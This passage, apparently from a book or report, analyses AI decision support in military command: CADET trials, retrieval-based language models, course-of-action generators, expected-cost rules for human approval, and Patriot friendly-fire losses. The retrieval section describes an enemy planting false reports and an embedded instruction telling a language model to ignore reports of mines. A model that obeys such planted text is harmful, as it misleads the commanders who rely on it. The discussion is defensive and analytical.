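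If CADET could not satisfy every constraint, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problems. The developers found that officers often knew how to solve a shortage or timing conflict in a way the knowledge base did not include, or were willing to accept the risk. The program was also good at details that people tend to neglect. Ground and colleagues report that users who wanted a drone over a target continuously often forgot to allow for the time each drone spends refuelling and in maintenance. CADET also warned planners when supply vehicles had fallen too far behind advancing combat units to support them.

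### The comparison with human staffs

Some experienced planners told the developers that tactics was an art and dismissed any attempt to automate it. Others feared that a computer's plans would be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. To compare CADET's plans with the staffs' own, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past US Army exercises, along with the staffs' handwritten planning tables. They gave CADET the same outlines, and a retired officer changed or deleted at most 2% to 3% of the entries in each result.

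The judges were nine senior officers, most of them still serving. Because officers might be biased for or against computers, the experimenters presented each plan in two styles, one that looked human and one that looked machine-made. They tidied the human plans to look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to the computer's plans to make them look human. This gave 20 packages. Each judge was to grade four randomly chosen packages, no two from the same scenario, without knowing how the plans were produced. The judges scored feasibility and completeness from 1 to 10, with 5 as typical of current practice, and also compared each plan with those they usually saw.

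CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues concluded that the tool performed as well as human staffs, but the data support a weaker claim. Nine judges grading four packages each would have produced about 18 sets of grades on each side, and with so wide a spread, a real difference of a full point could easily have gone undetected. The plans' appearance may have affected the grades more than whether CADET or a human staff wrote them. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original style, which implies an average of about 5 for the same plans after tidying, although a gap of that size could also be chance in so small a sample.

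The difference in speed is harder to dispute. CADET and its reviewer needed about 0.4 person-hours per plan, not counting the time to enter the outline, against an estimated 16 for a human staff. That is 40 times faster, though Kott and colleagues call it "almost two orders of magnitude", which would be closer to 100 times. Nobody had recorded the staffs' hours, so the estimate of 16 comes from people who had taken part in or watched similar exercises. Even if it were twice the true figure, the tool would still have been 20 times faster.

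The judges graded the plans on paper, and nobody fought the battles, even in simulation. People had written every outline, so the experiment tested how well CADET filled in a commander's idea, not whether a machine could supply one. In a separate experiment at Fort Leavenworth, one team of officers planned by hand while another used a set of tools that included CADET. The team with the tools finished much sooner with plans of similar quality, and the observers saw no sign that it had begun planning by rote.

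Officers unexpectedly struggled to follow CADET's plan, even though it came in the same kind of table that staffs draw up themselves. Kott and colleagues suspect that such a table works as shorthand for one's own thinking but is much less useful for conveying someone else's. Users could also go through the plan about ten tasks at a time and intervene as it grew, but they typically did so only a few times before they trusted the program and let it run to the end. Staff who stop reading a trace lose its protection, which is part of the wider problem of automation bias.

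### Language models that read the files

To build rules and ontologies, people have to put knowledge into a fixed form, but most of a headquarters' knowledge is in ordinary prose, which a language model can read. In retrieval-augmented generation, another program responds to each question by fetching documents from a knowledge base, and the model answers from those documents.

First, the program splits the documents into short passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question. It then measures how closely the question's list *q* matches each passage's list *p*, often with the formula

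similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

which gives 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The program places the best-matching passages in front of the model along with the question. The model writes an answer, ideally with a reference for each claim.

The major might ask, "Which route is safest for tonight's convoy?" Suppose the drone report scores 0.82, the road survey 0.79, and the patrol's message, which reads "fresh spoil by culvert", 0.38. If the program fetches only the two highest-scoring items, the model never receives the message about the digging and recommends the valley road in fluent prose, with two accurate references. The missing fact has the same effect here as it did on the inference engine, but the cause is harder to find because no one wrote a rule that excluded the message.

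The model can misread even the right passages. A patrol may report that a road is clear as far as the culvert, and the model may describe the whole road as clear. A survey from before the last flood may match the question better than this morning's correction. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper written mainly by Georgetown researchers, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that language models confidently state falsehoods and make up justifications that suit the user's expectations. They cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

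An inference engine's trace records the steps that led to its conclusion. A language model's explanation is also generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. References help, since the major can open the survey and check the date. They show which documents the model received, but not why it gave one more weight than another.

An enemy can exploit this by planting documents. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list poisoned data among the risks of these systems, and expect future ones to take in social media, purchased data and military chat. Each added source gives an enemy another place to plant false information. A false post claiming that trucks used the valley road safely this afternoon could end up among the retrieved passages. The model also receives the passages and the question as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in a planted document,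 such as one to disregard reports of digging. A rule engine can also be given false facts, but a sentence in a report cannot change its rules.

### From orders to ranked plans

COA-GPT, a US Army system from 2024, uses a language model to draft courses of action. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, pays particular attention to it in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. Gallitelli sees unprecedented opportunities to speed up operations, produce several plans and reduce staff workload, but the article is subtitled "The Forgotten Lessons on the Nature of War". Producing several plans quickly does not show that any of them would work.

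Designs from 2026 give language models a smaller part in a larger system. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a paper from South Korea's defence ministry, a university and a defence research agency, proposes a system that covers the whole of planning. A language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts its purpose and its stated and implied tasks. Other models interpret images, video and speech. Simple written rules are enough to describe the general features of the area. The system then generates several plans, simulates each one against the enemy's most likely plan, and ranks them by probability of success, expected losses and reliability.

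In an example from Park and colleagues, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. Ridges across its path favour the defenders, who have two companies and a platoon in front and most of another company behind. Park and colleagues believe current AI could generate every feasible plan from such information. They call for the most precision in reading the order, because a mistake there would carry through to all the plans.

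Estimating the enemy's positions carries a similar risk. Scouts and sensors find only some of the enemy's units, so a model trained on enemy doctrine estimates where the rest are likely to be. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, but the simulation uses both. If it gives a plan a 70% chance of success, that figure depends partly on the assumption that the enemy has followed its own doctrine. The proposed architecture requires the system to explain to commanders how it arrived at each outcome.

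Probasco and colleagues offer several reasons to distrust such a number. One is context shift, in which models tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on. A model trained to recognise flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston might not recognise them in Germany. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War also changes habits, and an enemy has good reason to behave in ways that the training data does not cover.

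The data are also sparse and uneven. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of measurements and well-understood physical laws, yet they can predict reliably only about a week ahead. For an event such as an uprising, there may be a few hundred past cases at most. In war, units with poor communications are missing from the data, a busy sensor can make one area look more important than it is, and some enemies hide better than others. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records, just as knowing the results of a thousand tosses of a fair coin does not help predict the next one.

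Probasco and colleagues suggest more careful wording than "a 90% chance of an uprising", which is a prediction. If the system instead reports that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, the user can ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the present one. CSET, the Georgetown centre, published similar warnings in 2025 and added that traditional intelligence analysis can be more valuable where combat data are scarce.

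The Georgetown researchers worry about all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, draft plans and send commands to a drone, all through the same chat window. Nobody can test every use of such a tool, and its friendly tone encourages people to try new ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore accept language models only for narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of a document that are safe to share with allies.

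### How far the brigade could delegate each task

A commander can leave more to a program if the staff can trace its steps, testers have measured how often it is wrong, and its task has clear limits. A single system can meet these conditions for some tasks but not others, so the brigade would have to check them for each task.

| Task | Can the staff trace it? | How could a tester check it? | How far could it go? |
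|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out bridges too weak for the trucks | Yes, from two numbers and one rule | Try every vehicle on every bridge in the knowledge base | The program removes the route and displays the reason |
| Working out timings and fuel for a chosen route | Yes, but the list may be long | Compare it with experienced planners' work and with past convoys | The program drafts the order, and an officer approves it |
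| Turning patrol messages into facts | Yes, if the original message stays attached | Count the errors on old messages whose meaning is known | The program files the facts, and a person confirms any that would open or close a route |
| Estimating the chance of an ambush | Only in part | Few comparable cases exist | Advice only |

Rules can automate much of a narrow task such as air defence. By the 1980s, the American Patriot and Aegis systems could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that function on. Planning a brigade's route has no such narrow limits, because civilians, weather, rumours and an inventive enemy all affect it, and no one can write rules for all of them.

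Readable rules are not always safer. CADET's loss estimates started from published equations based on past battles. When the results did not match what users expected, the developers changed the equations to fit the judgement of officer panels. Anyone could read the new equations, but the officers and the users may have had the same misconceptions, and users have little reason to look for errors in results that match their expectations. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated. An image classifier that nobody can read, but that testers have tried on thousands of pictures from the region and season in which it will be used, may deserve more freedom than a clear equation that nobody has checked against real battles.

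Readable rules can also have gaps. Kott and colleagues print CADET's procedure for a unit that has to lay a minefield. The program schedules a full resupply if the unit is short of both ammunition and fuel, and refuelling if it is short of fuel alone. The printed procedure has no branch for a unit with enough fuel but too few mines, although the accompanying description calls for a resupply in that case. The software itself may have handled the case correctly. A supply officer could find the gap by reading the procedure. In a trained network, the same gap would probably appear only in a test of that exact combination, or when a unit arrived with too few mines.

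## How a level is chosen for a given decision

An officer who understands how the program reaches its recommendations must still decide how much it may do without approval. The oldest method compares the strengths of people and machines. A 1951 list edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts gives judgement, improvisation and pattern recognition as human strengths, and speed, repetition and calculation as machine strengths. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes two cruder policies, automating every task the technology can perform or automating only those a machine does more cheaply than an operator.

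None of these policies takes close account of the particular decision. Inagaki repeats Sheridan's objection that Fitts's list is useful only with data about the context, and that such data mostly do not exist. Whether the person or the machine is better at a task can also change during a night, because an operator who reads a map better than the computer at nine in the evening may read it worse at four in the morning. In 1997 specialists formally debated whether anyone could ever divide work rationally between people and machines. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) lists two speakers on each side.

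Designers can now choose a level more explicitly by calculating the expected harm from errors at each level, combining expert ratings, or fixing permissions for each type of use.

### Counting errors with and without approval

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) starts with the task of noticing a failure, and assigns it to the person or the machine, whichever has the lower expected cost. The designer estimates how likely a failure is, how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and the cost or benefit of each outcome. Multiplying each outcome's cost or benefit by its probability and adding the results gives the expected cost, which is the average over many repetitions.

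The same reasoning can compare approval mode with a machine acting alone. Suppose a share *e* of the program's movement orders are wrong. An officer reviews every order, catches a share *s* of the wrong ones, and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct ones. The error rate under approval is then

e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the share of orders that are wrong and get past the officer, and the second is the share that are correct but that the officer spoils. With invented figures of e = 0.05, s = 0.6 and f = 0.02, the total share of wrong orders is 0.039, against 0.05 for the machine alone. If the officer catches only three errors in ten, the total rises to 0.054, which is worse than the machine alone. The table gives the same cases per 1,000 orders and adds a case with a better machine.

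| Invented case | Errors by the machine alone | Wrong orders the officer misses | Correct orders the officer overrules | Errors under approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.05, s = 0.6, f = 0.02 | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| e = 0.05, s = 0.3, f = 0.02 | 50 | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| e = 0.01, s = 0.6, f = 0.02 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Requiring an officer's approval reduces the number of errors only if the officer stops more wrong orders than he or she spoils correct ones. If the officer spoils 2% of correct orders and the program gets 5% of its orders wrong, the officer has to catch more than 38% of the program's errors. If the program gets only 1% wrong, even an officer who catches every error does harm, because in 1,000 orders he or she prevents 10 wrong ones but spoils about 20 correct ones. An officer who improves a mediocre program can therefore make a good one worse while working in the same way.

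The same formula works for veto mode if the designer accounts for proposals that nobody reviews in time. If the major sees only half of them before the five minutes run out, *s* and *f* both fall by half. In the table's first case, the error rate becomes 0.0445, so the veto lowers it half as much as approval would.

The formula assumes that an officer who catches an error always replaces it with a correct order. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops this assumption in a mathematical model of civilian work, where a worker who detects an AI error redoes the task and may also fail. If the officer's replacement orders are right only 80% of the time, the first case gives 0.045 instead of 0.039. However, the paper's model ignores the possibility that a worker might overrule a correct AI output, so it makes checking look safer than the formula does.

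### Unequal costs and the cost of waiting

The formula treats all errors alike, but sending trucks onto a mined road is worse than sending them the long way round. If M is the cost of a machine error that gets through, O the cost of overruling a correct order, and D the cost of the delay that each review causes, the expected cost under approval is

e(1 − s)M + (1 − e)fO + D

When the machine acts alone, the expected harm per order is eM. Suppose M is 100 units, because a wrong order loses trucks and drivers, and O is 10, because overruling a correct order only delays the delivery. The expected harm is then 5 units. If the hurried officer, who catches three errors in ten, must approve each order, it is 3.69 units plus the harm from waiting for approval. Approval increases the number of errors but reduces the harm they cause, and is worth having as long as the wait adds less than 1.31 units.

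The balance of losses can also favour letting the machine act alone. Suppose an air defence system wastes a missile on a decoy in 5% of engagements, a loss of 10 each time, while overruling a correct engagement lets an enemy missile through, a loss of 100. The average loss per engagement is 0.5 with the machine alone and 2.1 with approval by the careful officer, who catches six errors in ten, even before counting any delay. But if the machine's errors consist of firing at friendly airliners, and somebody sets that loss at 1,000, the average is 50 with the machine alone and 21.9 with approval. The error rates are the same in both versions, so the change in the better option comes from a judgement about how bad an outcome is, which no sensor can supply.

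The harm from each minute of delay is rarely constant. Half an hour of checking at 22:00 does the convoy no harm, because the officer could hold the trucks until 03:00 and still meet the 05:00 deadline. Any delay beyond 03:00 makes them late. With a missile 40 seconds away, a one-minute review has the same result as refusing to fire.

An officer may not bear the same losses as the army when a decision fails. Huang and colleagues model workers who choose how much to check an AI's work, knowing that checking takes effort. In their worked illustration, the worker loses 6 units when a task fails and the institution loses 12. A worker can then rationally check less than the institution would want, even with no bias and no mistaken belief about the AI. The model also has sharp thresholds, where a slight difference in a worker's skill at finding errors determines whether the worker checks at all.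 These are mathematical results, not observations of officers, but they give a designer reason to be careful about assuming that *s* will stay at the value a trial produced.

### Severity, reversibility and time

Few staffs could estimate all these numbers for every decision, so designers also use criteria that an officer can judge directly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about AI agents in general, lists 11 characteristics of a task that bear on whether to hand it over. They include how severe a failure would be, how uncertain the situation is, how easy the result is to verify, and how reversible it is. The paper calls for stricter limits on sending an external email than on drafting one.

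The severity of a possible error can determine how sure an agent must be before it acts alone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) lets an agent act alone only if the probability that its action is properly authorised reaches a minimum, which never falls as the stakes rise. Below that minimum, the agent must ask or refrain. The expected-cost method can be used to set the minimum. If asking costs A, a wrong action costs C, and the person asked always answers correctly, the agent should act alone when its probability of being right is at least 1 − A/C. If A is 1 unit, the agent needs to be 90% sure when an error would cost 10 units, and 99.9% sure when it would cost 1,000. The 99.9% threshold works only if the agent is right 99.9% of the time when it reports that level of confidence.

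Reversibility changes with time. The major can recall a movement order without loss before 01:00, and with some loss until the trucks pass the last turning before the valley. After that, the order is close to irreversible. A refusal to act can also be irreversible. For example, a refusal to fire at an incoming missile can't be reversed once the missile has landed.

Whether there is time for human approval depends on how long a competent reviewer needs and how long the decision will still make a difference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes that if the reviewer needs longer than the decision allows, the action should no longer wait for approval. The machine then acts alone within set limits, and people keep a tested way to stop it before the consequences arrive. The paper favours wider autonomy for actions that people can reverse, verify and confine,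 and acknowledges that physical systems would need separate treatment because their effects are often irreversible.

That reservation matters a great deal in war because the time rule alone would give machines the most freedom over the fastest decisions, including some that kill people. A lack of time for human approval does not mean that the machine should act. The commander could instead forgo the action or arrange for the decision to be made earlier.

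| Decision | Result of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Time for review | What the criteria favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a fuel report | A wrong total | Yes, if somebody notices before planners use it | Hours | The program files it, and staff check a sample |
| Choosing the convoy's route at 22:00 | Loss of trucks and drivers | Until the last turning | Three hours | Approval mode |
| Redirecting the convoy on the road | The same | Perhaps for a few minutes | Minutes | Approval mode if an officer can answer in time |
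| Firing at an apparent incoming missile | Destruction of a friendly aircraft, or a missile strike if the system holds fire | No | Seconds | Severity favours approval, and time rules it out |
| Striking a building chosen yesterday | Deaths of the people inside | No | Often hours | A person decides, with time to investigate |

The level can also depend on how good the program's information about the situation is. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026), a civilian paper, proposes assigning authority based partly on how recent and consistent the controlling software's information about a piece of equipment is. A brigade could apply this idea to roads by letting the program redirect trucks by itself only if a patrol has reported on the new route in the past hour and no other report contradicts it. However, a recent report can still be false, and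 an enemy can keep planting new false reports.

### Turning experts' ratings into a level

Where nobody has measured error rates, a designer can ask experts instead. Liu, Chen and Kong (2014), in *Decision allocation method of intelligent command and control system based on ULMADM*, published such a method in Chinese, and their English paper applies it to the aircraft formation described earlier. The abbreviation stands for "uncertain linguistic multiple attribute decision making", a technique for calculating with verbal ratings. The method has five steps:

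1. List the decision functions that the command system has to perform.
2. Set aside those that plainly suit either a person or a machine, and those that policies or regulations restrict.
3. For each remaining function, have experts rate how much eight human strengths and eight machine strengths contribute to it.
4. Compare the two results to obtain a range of levels on the ten-level scale.
5. Have experts rate each level in that range against several criteria, and choose the one with the best overall rating.

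An expert may answer with a range, such as "comparatively good" to "good". The method converts the words to numbers on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 is normal, so this answer becomes the interval from 2 to 3. The strengths include creativity, pattern recognition and learning from experience for humans, and fast computing, multi-tasking and continuous operation for machines.

For target clustering (sorting targets into groups), the weighted ratings run from 1.138 to 2.224 for people and from 0.942 to 2.482 for machines. These intervals overlap heavily, so Liu and colleagues calculate a "possible degree" *p* to which the human rating is at least as high as the machine's, and get 0.538. They then multiply 1 − *p* by 10, round down to 4, and include one level on either side, which gives a range of levels 3 to 5.

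This step seems to contain an arithmetical slip. With the intervals as printed, the paper's formula gives

p = 1 − (2.482 − 1.138) / (1.086 + 1.540) = 0.488

where 1.086 and 1.540 are the widths of the two intervals. The range would then be 4 to 6, which drops level 3 and brings in level 6, or veto mode. The example also exposes a weakness in the rounding. A value slightly above 0.5 leads to levels 3 to 5 and a value slightly below it to levels 4 to 6, although no expert could feel the difference between them.

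In the last step, three experts rated levels 3, 4 and 5 on five criteria. The weights were 0.351 for the operator's mental workload, 0.284 for reliability, 0.227 for situation awareness, 0.074 for system cost and 0.037 for decision risk. Level 4 had the highest priority, at 0.409, followed by level 5 at 0.296 and level 3 at 0.295.

Risk has half the weight of cost in this example. A level that fell from the best possible risk rating to the worst would lose only 0.37 points, and an improvement of little more than one step in workload would make up for this. *Designing automation for human use* (2010) sets a similar order of priorities, with workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill as primary criteria and the risks of an action's consequences as secondary. That order may be reasonable for sorting targets on a screen, but it would be hard to defend for firing at them. Any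 method that adds up weighted ratings lets good ratings for convenience offset a poor one for safety, unless the designer also sets a minimum safety rating.

The averages also hide disagreement. One expert rated level 3 the best of the three on risk, and another rated level 5 the best. Level 4 has the lowest average of the three on situation awareness. On a simple average of the ratings, level 3 would overtake level 4 if situation awareness had slightly more than 40% of the total weight, so a commander who cares most about understanding the battle could reach a different level from the same ratings. Showing the weights next to the recommendation would at least let the commander see this.

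Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (short for "men are better at, machines are better at"), object to the whole approach. They argue that automation changes how people work, so a comparison of existing strengths is out of date once the machine is in use. Liu and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect to adjust the allocation as commanders gain training and the technology improves. Their example does not test whether operators do better at level 4 than at level 3 or 5, which would be the obvious check.

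### Permissions by type of use

An armed force can also fix permissions in advance, without calculating anything for each decision. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica propose this for Brazil's navy, army and air force in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026). Their system would use AI agents, which plan their own steps and carry them out using databases, sensors and software tools.

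| Type of use | Data open to the agents | What the agents may do | Where the decision stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, financial and maintenance data | Search, combine and report, with no automated action that directly affects operational systems | With the institution's decision-makers |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data | Produce analyses and scenarios | With general officers and the Ministry of Defence |
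| Operational | Command-and-control data for a theatre of operations | Connect information and propose courses of action | With the operational commander |
| Tactical | Sensor data from a particular platform or unit, possibly live | Give immediate alerts and suggestions | With a person who directly controls any action affecting weapons |

The agents have the most autonomy in administrative work, but even there they produce only reports and analyses. The four types differ less in level of automation than in which data the agents may read and who must approve their proposals. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems needs approval, and the agents may not carry out kinetic or offensive actions by themselves.

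Rules like these are easy to audit and easy to apply, even for tired staff at night. They also don't require an error rate, which nobody has. But they assume that the type of use is a good guide to the danger. Adding up ammunition stocks looks administrative, but a wrong total could leave a battery without shells. The convoy draws on logistics data, moves under enemy drones and needs a tactical decision if the road turns out to be mined, so several rows of the table apply to it in one night. Unless the strictest applicable row takes precedence, whoever classifies the task can choose how much freedom the program has.

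The proposal also differs from the expected-cost method on air defence. That method could favour automatic fire when only seconds remain and delay would be very harmful. Braga and colleagues require human authorisation before any effect in their air defence example, because they want people to retain meaningful control over the use of force. Under this rule, the interception is missed if the person cannot answer in time.

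The architecture is a concept without a prototype. Braga and colleagues suggest testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and measuring, among other things, how often people override the agents and how long approval takes. The override rate alone would not be enough to estimate *s* or *f*. An officer who overrules 5% of a program's orders may be catching every error it makes, or missing every error and spoiling good orders. To tell which, the testers need to know which orders were wrong. Their plan to compare recommendations with expert-defined courses of action might partly provide that information.

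### Error rates that do not hold still

Expected-cost calculations need measured error rates that will stay roughly the same in war. Even a good test leaves much uncertainty. If testers find 5 errors in 100 orders, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.02, approval reduces errors only if the machine's error rate is above 3.2%, so the test would not show whether the officer helps or does harm.

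Testers can measure *s* by planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many the reviewer finds, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. The paper also proposes a separate figure for each class of fault when one system checks another, because the checker may be good at finding one kind and poor at another. Separate figures make sense for officers too. Suppose 30 of the program's 50 errors per 1,000 orders are wrong timings, and the other 20 come from discarded reports about mines. An officer who catches 27 of the timing errors and 3 of the mine errors has an *s* of 0.6, as in the first example, but misses 17 of the 20 most dangerous errors.

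The three rates may also depend on one another. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of automatic alarms that a person checks, concludes that the setting that works best for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and person together. A supplier who measures the error rate without an officer may therefore be measuring it at a setting that the brigade should not use. An officer who reads the same faulty sensor as the program is likely to share its errors. Training, fatigue and workload also change *s* and *f*.

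One of the inputs Sheridan and Parasuraman require is how often the danger occurs, and war changes that frequency. Suppose a program misses 10% of mined roads and raises a false alarm on 20% of clear ones, while the staff miss 30% and raise false alarms on 5%. Missing a mined road counts as a loss of 100 units, and a needless detour as a loss of 10. If one road in ten is mined, the expected loss per road is 2.8 for the program and 3.45 for the staff, so the program should do the job. If one road in a hundred is mined, the losses are 2.08 and about 0.8, so the job should go back to the staff. The two are equal when about 7% of roads are mined. The enemy decides how many roads to mine, so the rate can cross that threshold without warning.

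The program may change as well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that established methods rely on eight assumptions, such as repeatable behaviour and stable objectives, all of which AI agents weaken. An agent that remembers earlier sessions differs somewhat from the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it. Errors can also build up along a chain of steps. If each of five steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 4.9%, and an early mistake that misleads the later steps could make the outcome worse. The review does not cover simple rule-based systems, whose test results should stay valid for longer.

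Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, such as those about a system with a closely defined mission and measured variation between runs. They want each piece of evidence to have expiry conditions, and the remaining uncertainty to have a named owner. CSET similarly recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what context a unit may use a decision support system. For the convoy, the brigade might accept a measured error rate for this season and this road network, and return to approval mode if the enemy starts using a new kind of mine.

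### Whether to delegate at all

A calculation can compare only the levels that somebody has already decided to permit. Liu and colleagues remove functions that policy restricts before experts rate anything. The Brazilian proposal excludes autonomous offensive action however accurate the agents become. If law or ethics reserves a decision for people, they must still make it even if the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1%.

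People who object to a machine deciding whom to kill often object to the delegation itself, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Assigning a very high cost to the outcomes that trouble people most does not answer this objection. Somebody would still have to decide how many delayed convoys equal one dead civilian, and the expected-cost method would favor a sufficiently accurate machine however high the cost, as long as it is finite.

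Where a rule forbids removing the officer from a decision, the formula can still show when the officer adds more errors than he or she catches. The commander could then give the officer more time, a separate source of information or fewer proposals to review, or withdraw the program from that decision.

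## How a level is set, held and changed in operation

After a commander chooses a level, someone has to enter it into the system, the crew has to work within it, and someone has to change it when conditions change. Air defence crews have the longest experience of this, because aircraft and missiles arrive too fast for a staff to discuss each one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces American automation of air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE combined radar reports into a running record, or track, of each aircraft and highlighted the defences within range, but operators still ordered the engagements.

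### Aegis and its stored responses

The first ship with Aegis, a combat system for defending the US fleet, entered service in 1983. The US Navy describes the system's core as the command and decision computer, which merges data from several sensors into one track for each threat. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds the Navy's ships, Aegis takes only seconds to go from detecting a threat to engaging it.

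No crew can fully assess a missile in that time, so the crew makes part of the decision beforehand by storing if-then statements in the computer. The Navy calls these statements doctrine, a narrower use of the word than the Army's. Here is an invented example: "If a track has no friendly identification, is closing on the ship faster than a set speed, and has come within a set range, then engage it." It works like the convoy rules in the brigade's knowledge base, except that its conclusion is an action.

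Changing the last few words of a doctrine rule changes the level. "Then alert the operator" is decision support, "then prepare to fire and wait for consent" is approval mode, and "then engage it" lets the system fire unless somebody stops it. One ship can therefore use several levels at once, such as automatic fire against fast, low-flying missiles and approval for everything else. A Navy specification for ships' technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust a combat system's automatic reactions. It also requires the manuals to explain what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, so that officers can write sensible doctrine for their own ship.

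The officers can debate a statement for hours before the computer applies it in seconds. But they have to foresee what will meet its conditions. If they set the conditions too broadly, the ship may fire at something none of them had in mind.

### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's ground-based Patriot system, in service since 1984, defends troops and bases. In semi-automatic mode (an approval mode), it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode (a veto mode), it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

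Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist. A contractor's engineer told him that the designers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, planners could accept a high risk of mistaken shots. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its logic handled ambiguous cases badly. Crews in automatic mode also had few points at which they could influence an engagement, so the choice was close to all or nothing.

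The Army therefore initially told crews not to use automatic mode. They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic operation. Patriot's apparent success made the Army confident in automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but says his arguments had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

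### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals, coming straight at them. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had.

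The crew had several possible checks, all of them weak:

- It could send the aircraft an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The equipment for the encrypted query worked, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its own IFF had lost power without any warning in the cockpit.
- Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
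- Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach the battalion only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
- The crew could wait. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The lack of a reply to the encrypted query was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the computer had already used it as one sign of a hostile missile when making its classification. The unencrypted query might also have failed if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, though the inquiry still listed the missing codes as a contributory factor.

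It is unclear how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may start from different moments. Either way, the crew had little time to investigate, and they had learned to trust the system and fire early.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any engagement, and in effect they added an approval step. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

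Radar interference then produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed, killing the pilot.

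The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had hit an aircraft. The switch was also ambiguous, because the director understood "ready" as a preparation when it was the software's last condition for firing.

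In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

### What the Army learned about its crews

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the losses, and Hawley traced them to decisions made years earlier. Developers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out whether people could do it. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but this did not reach the training courses. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system without question, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key posts. The Army's board judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

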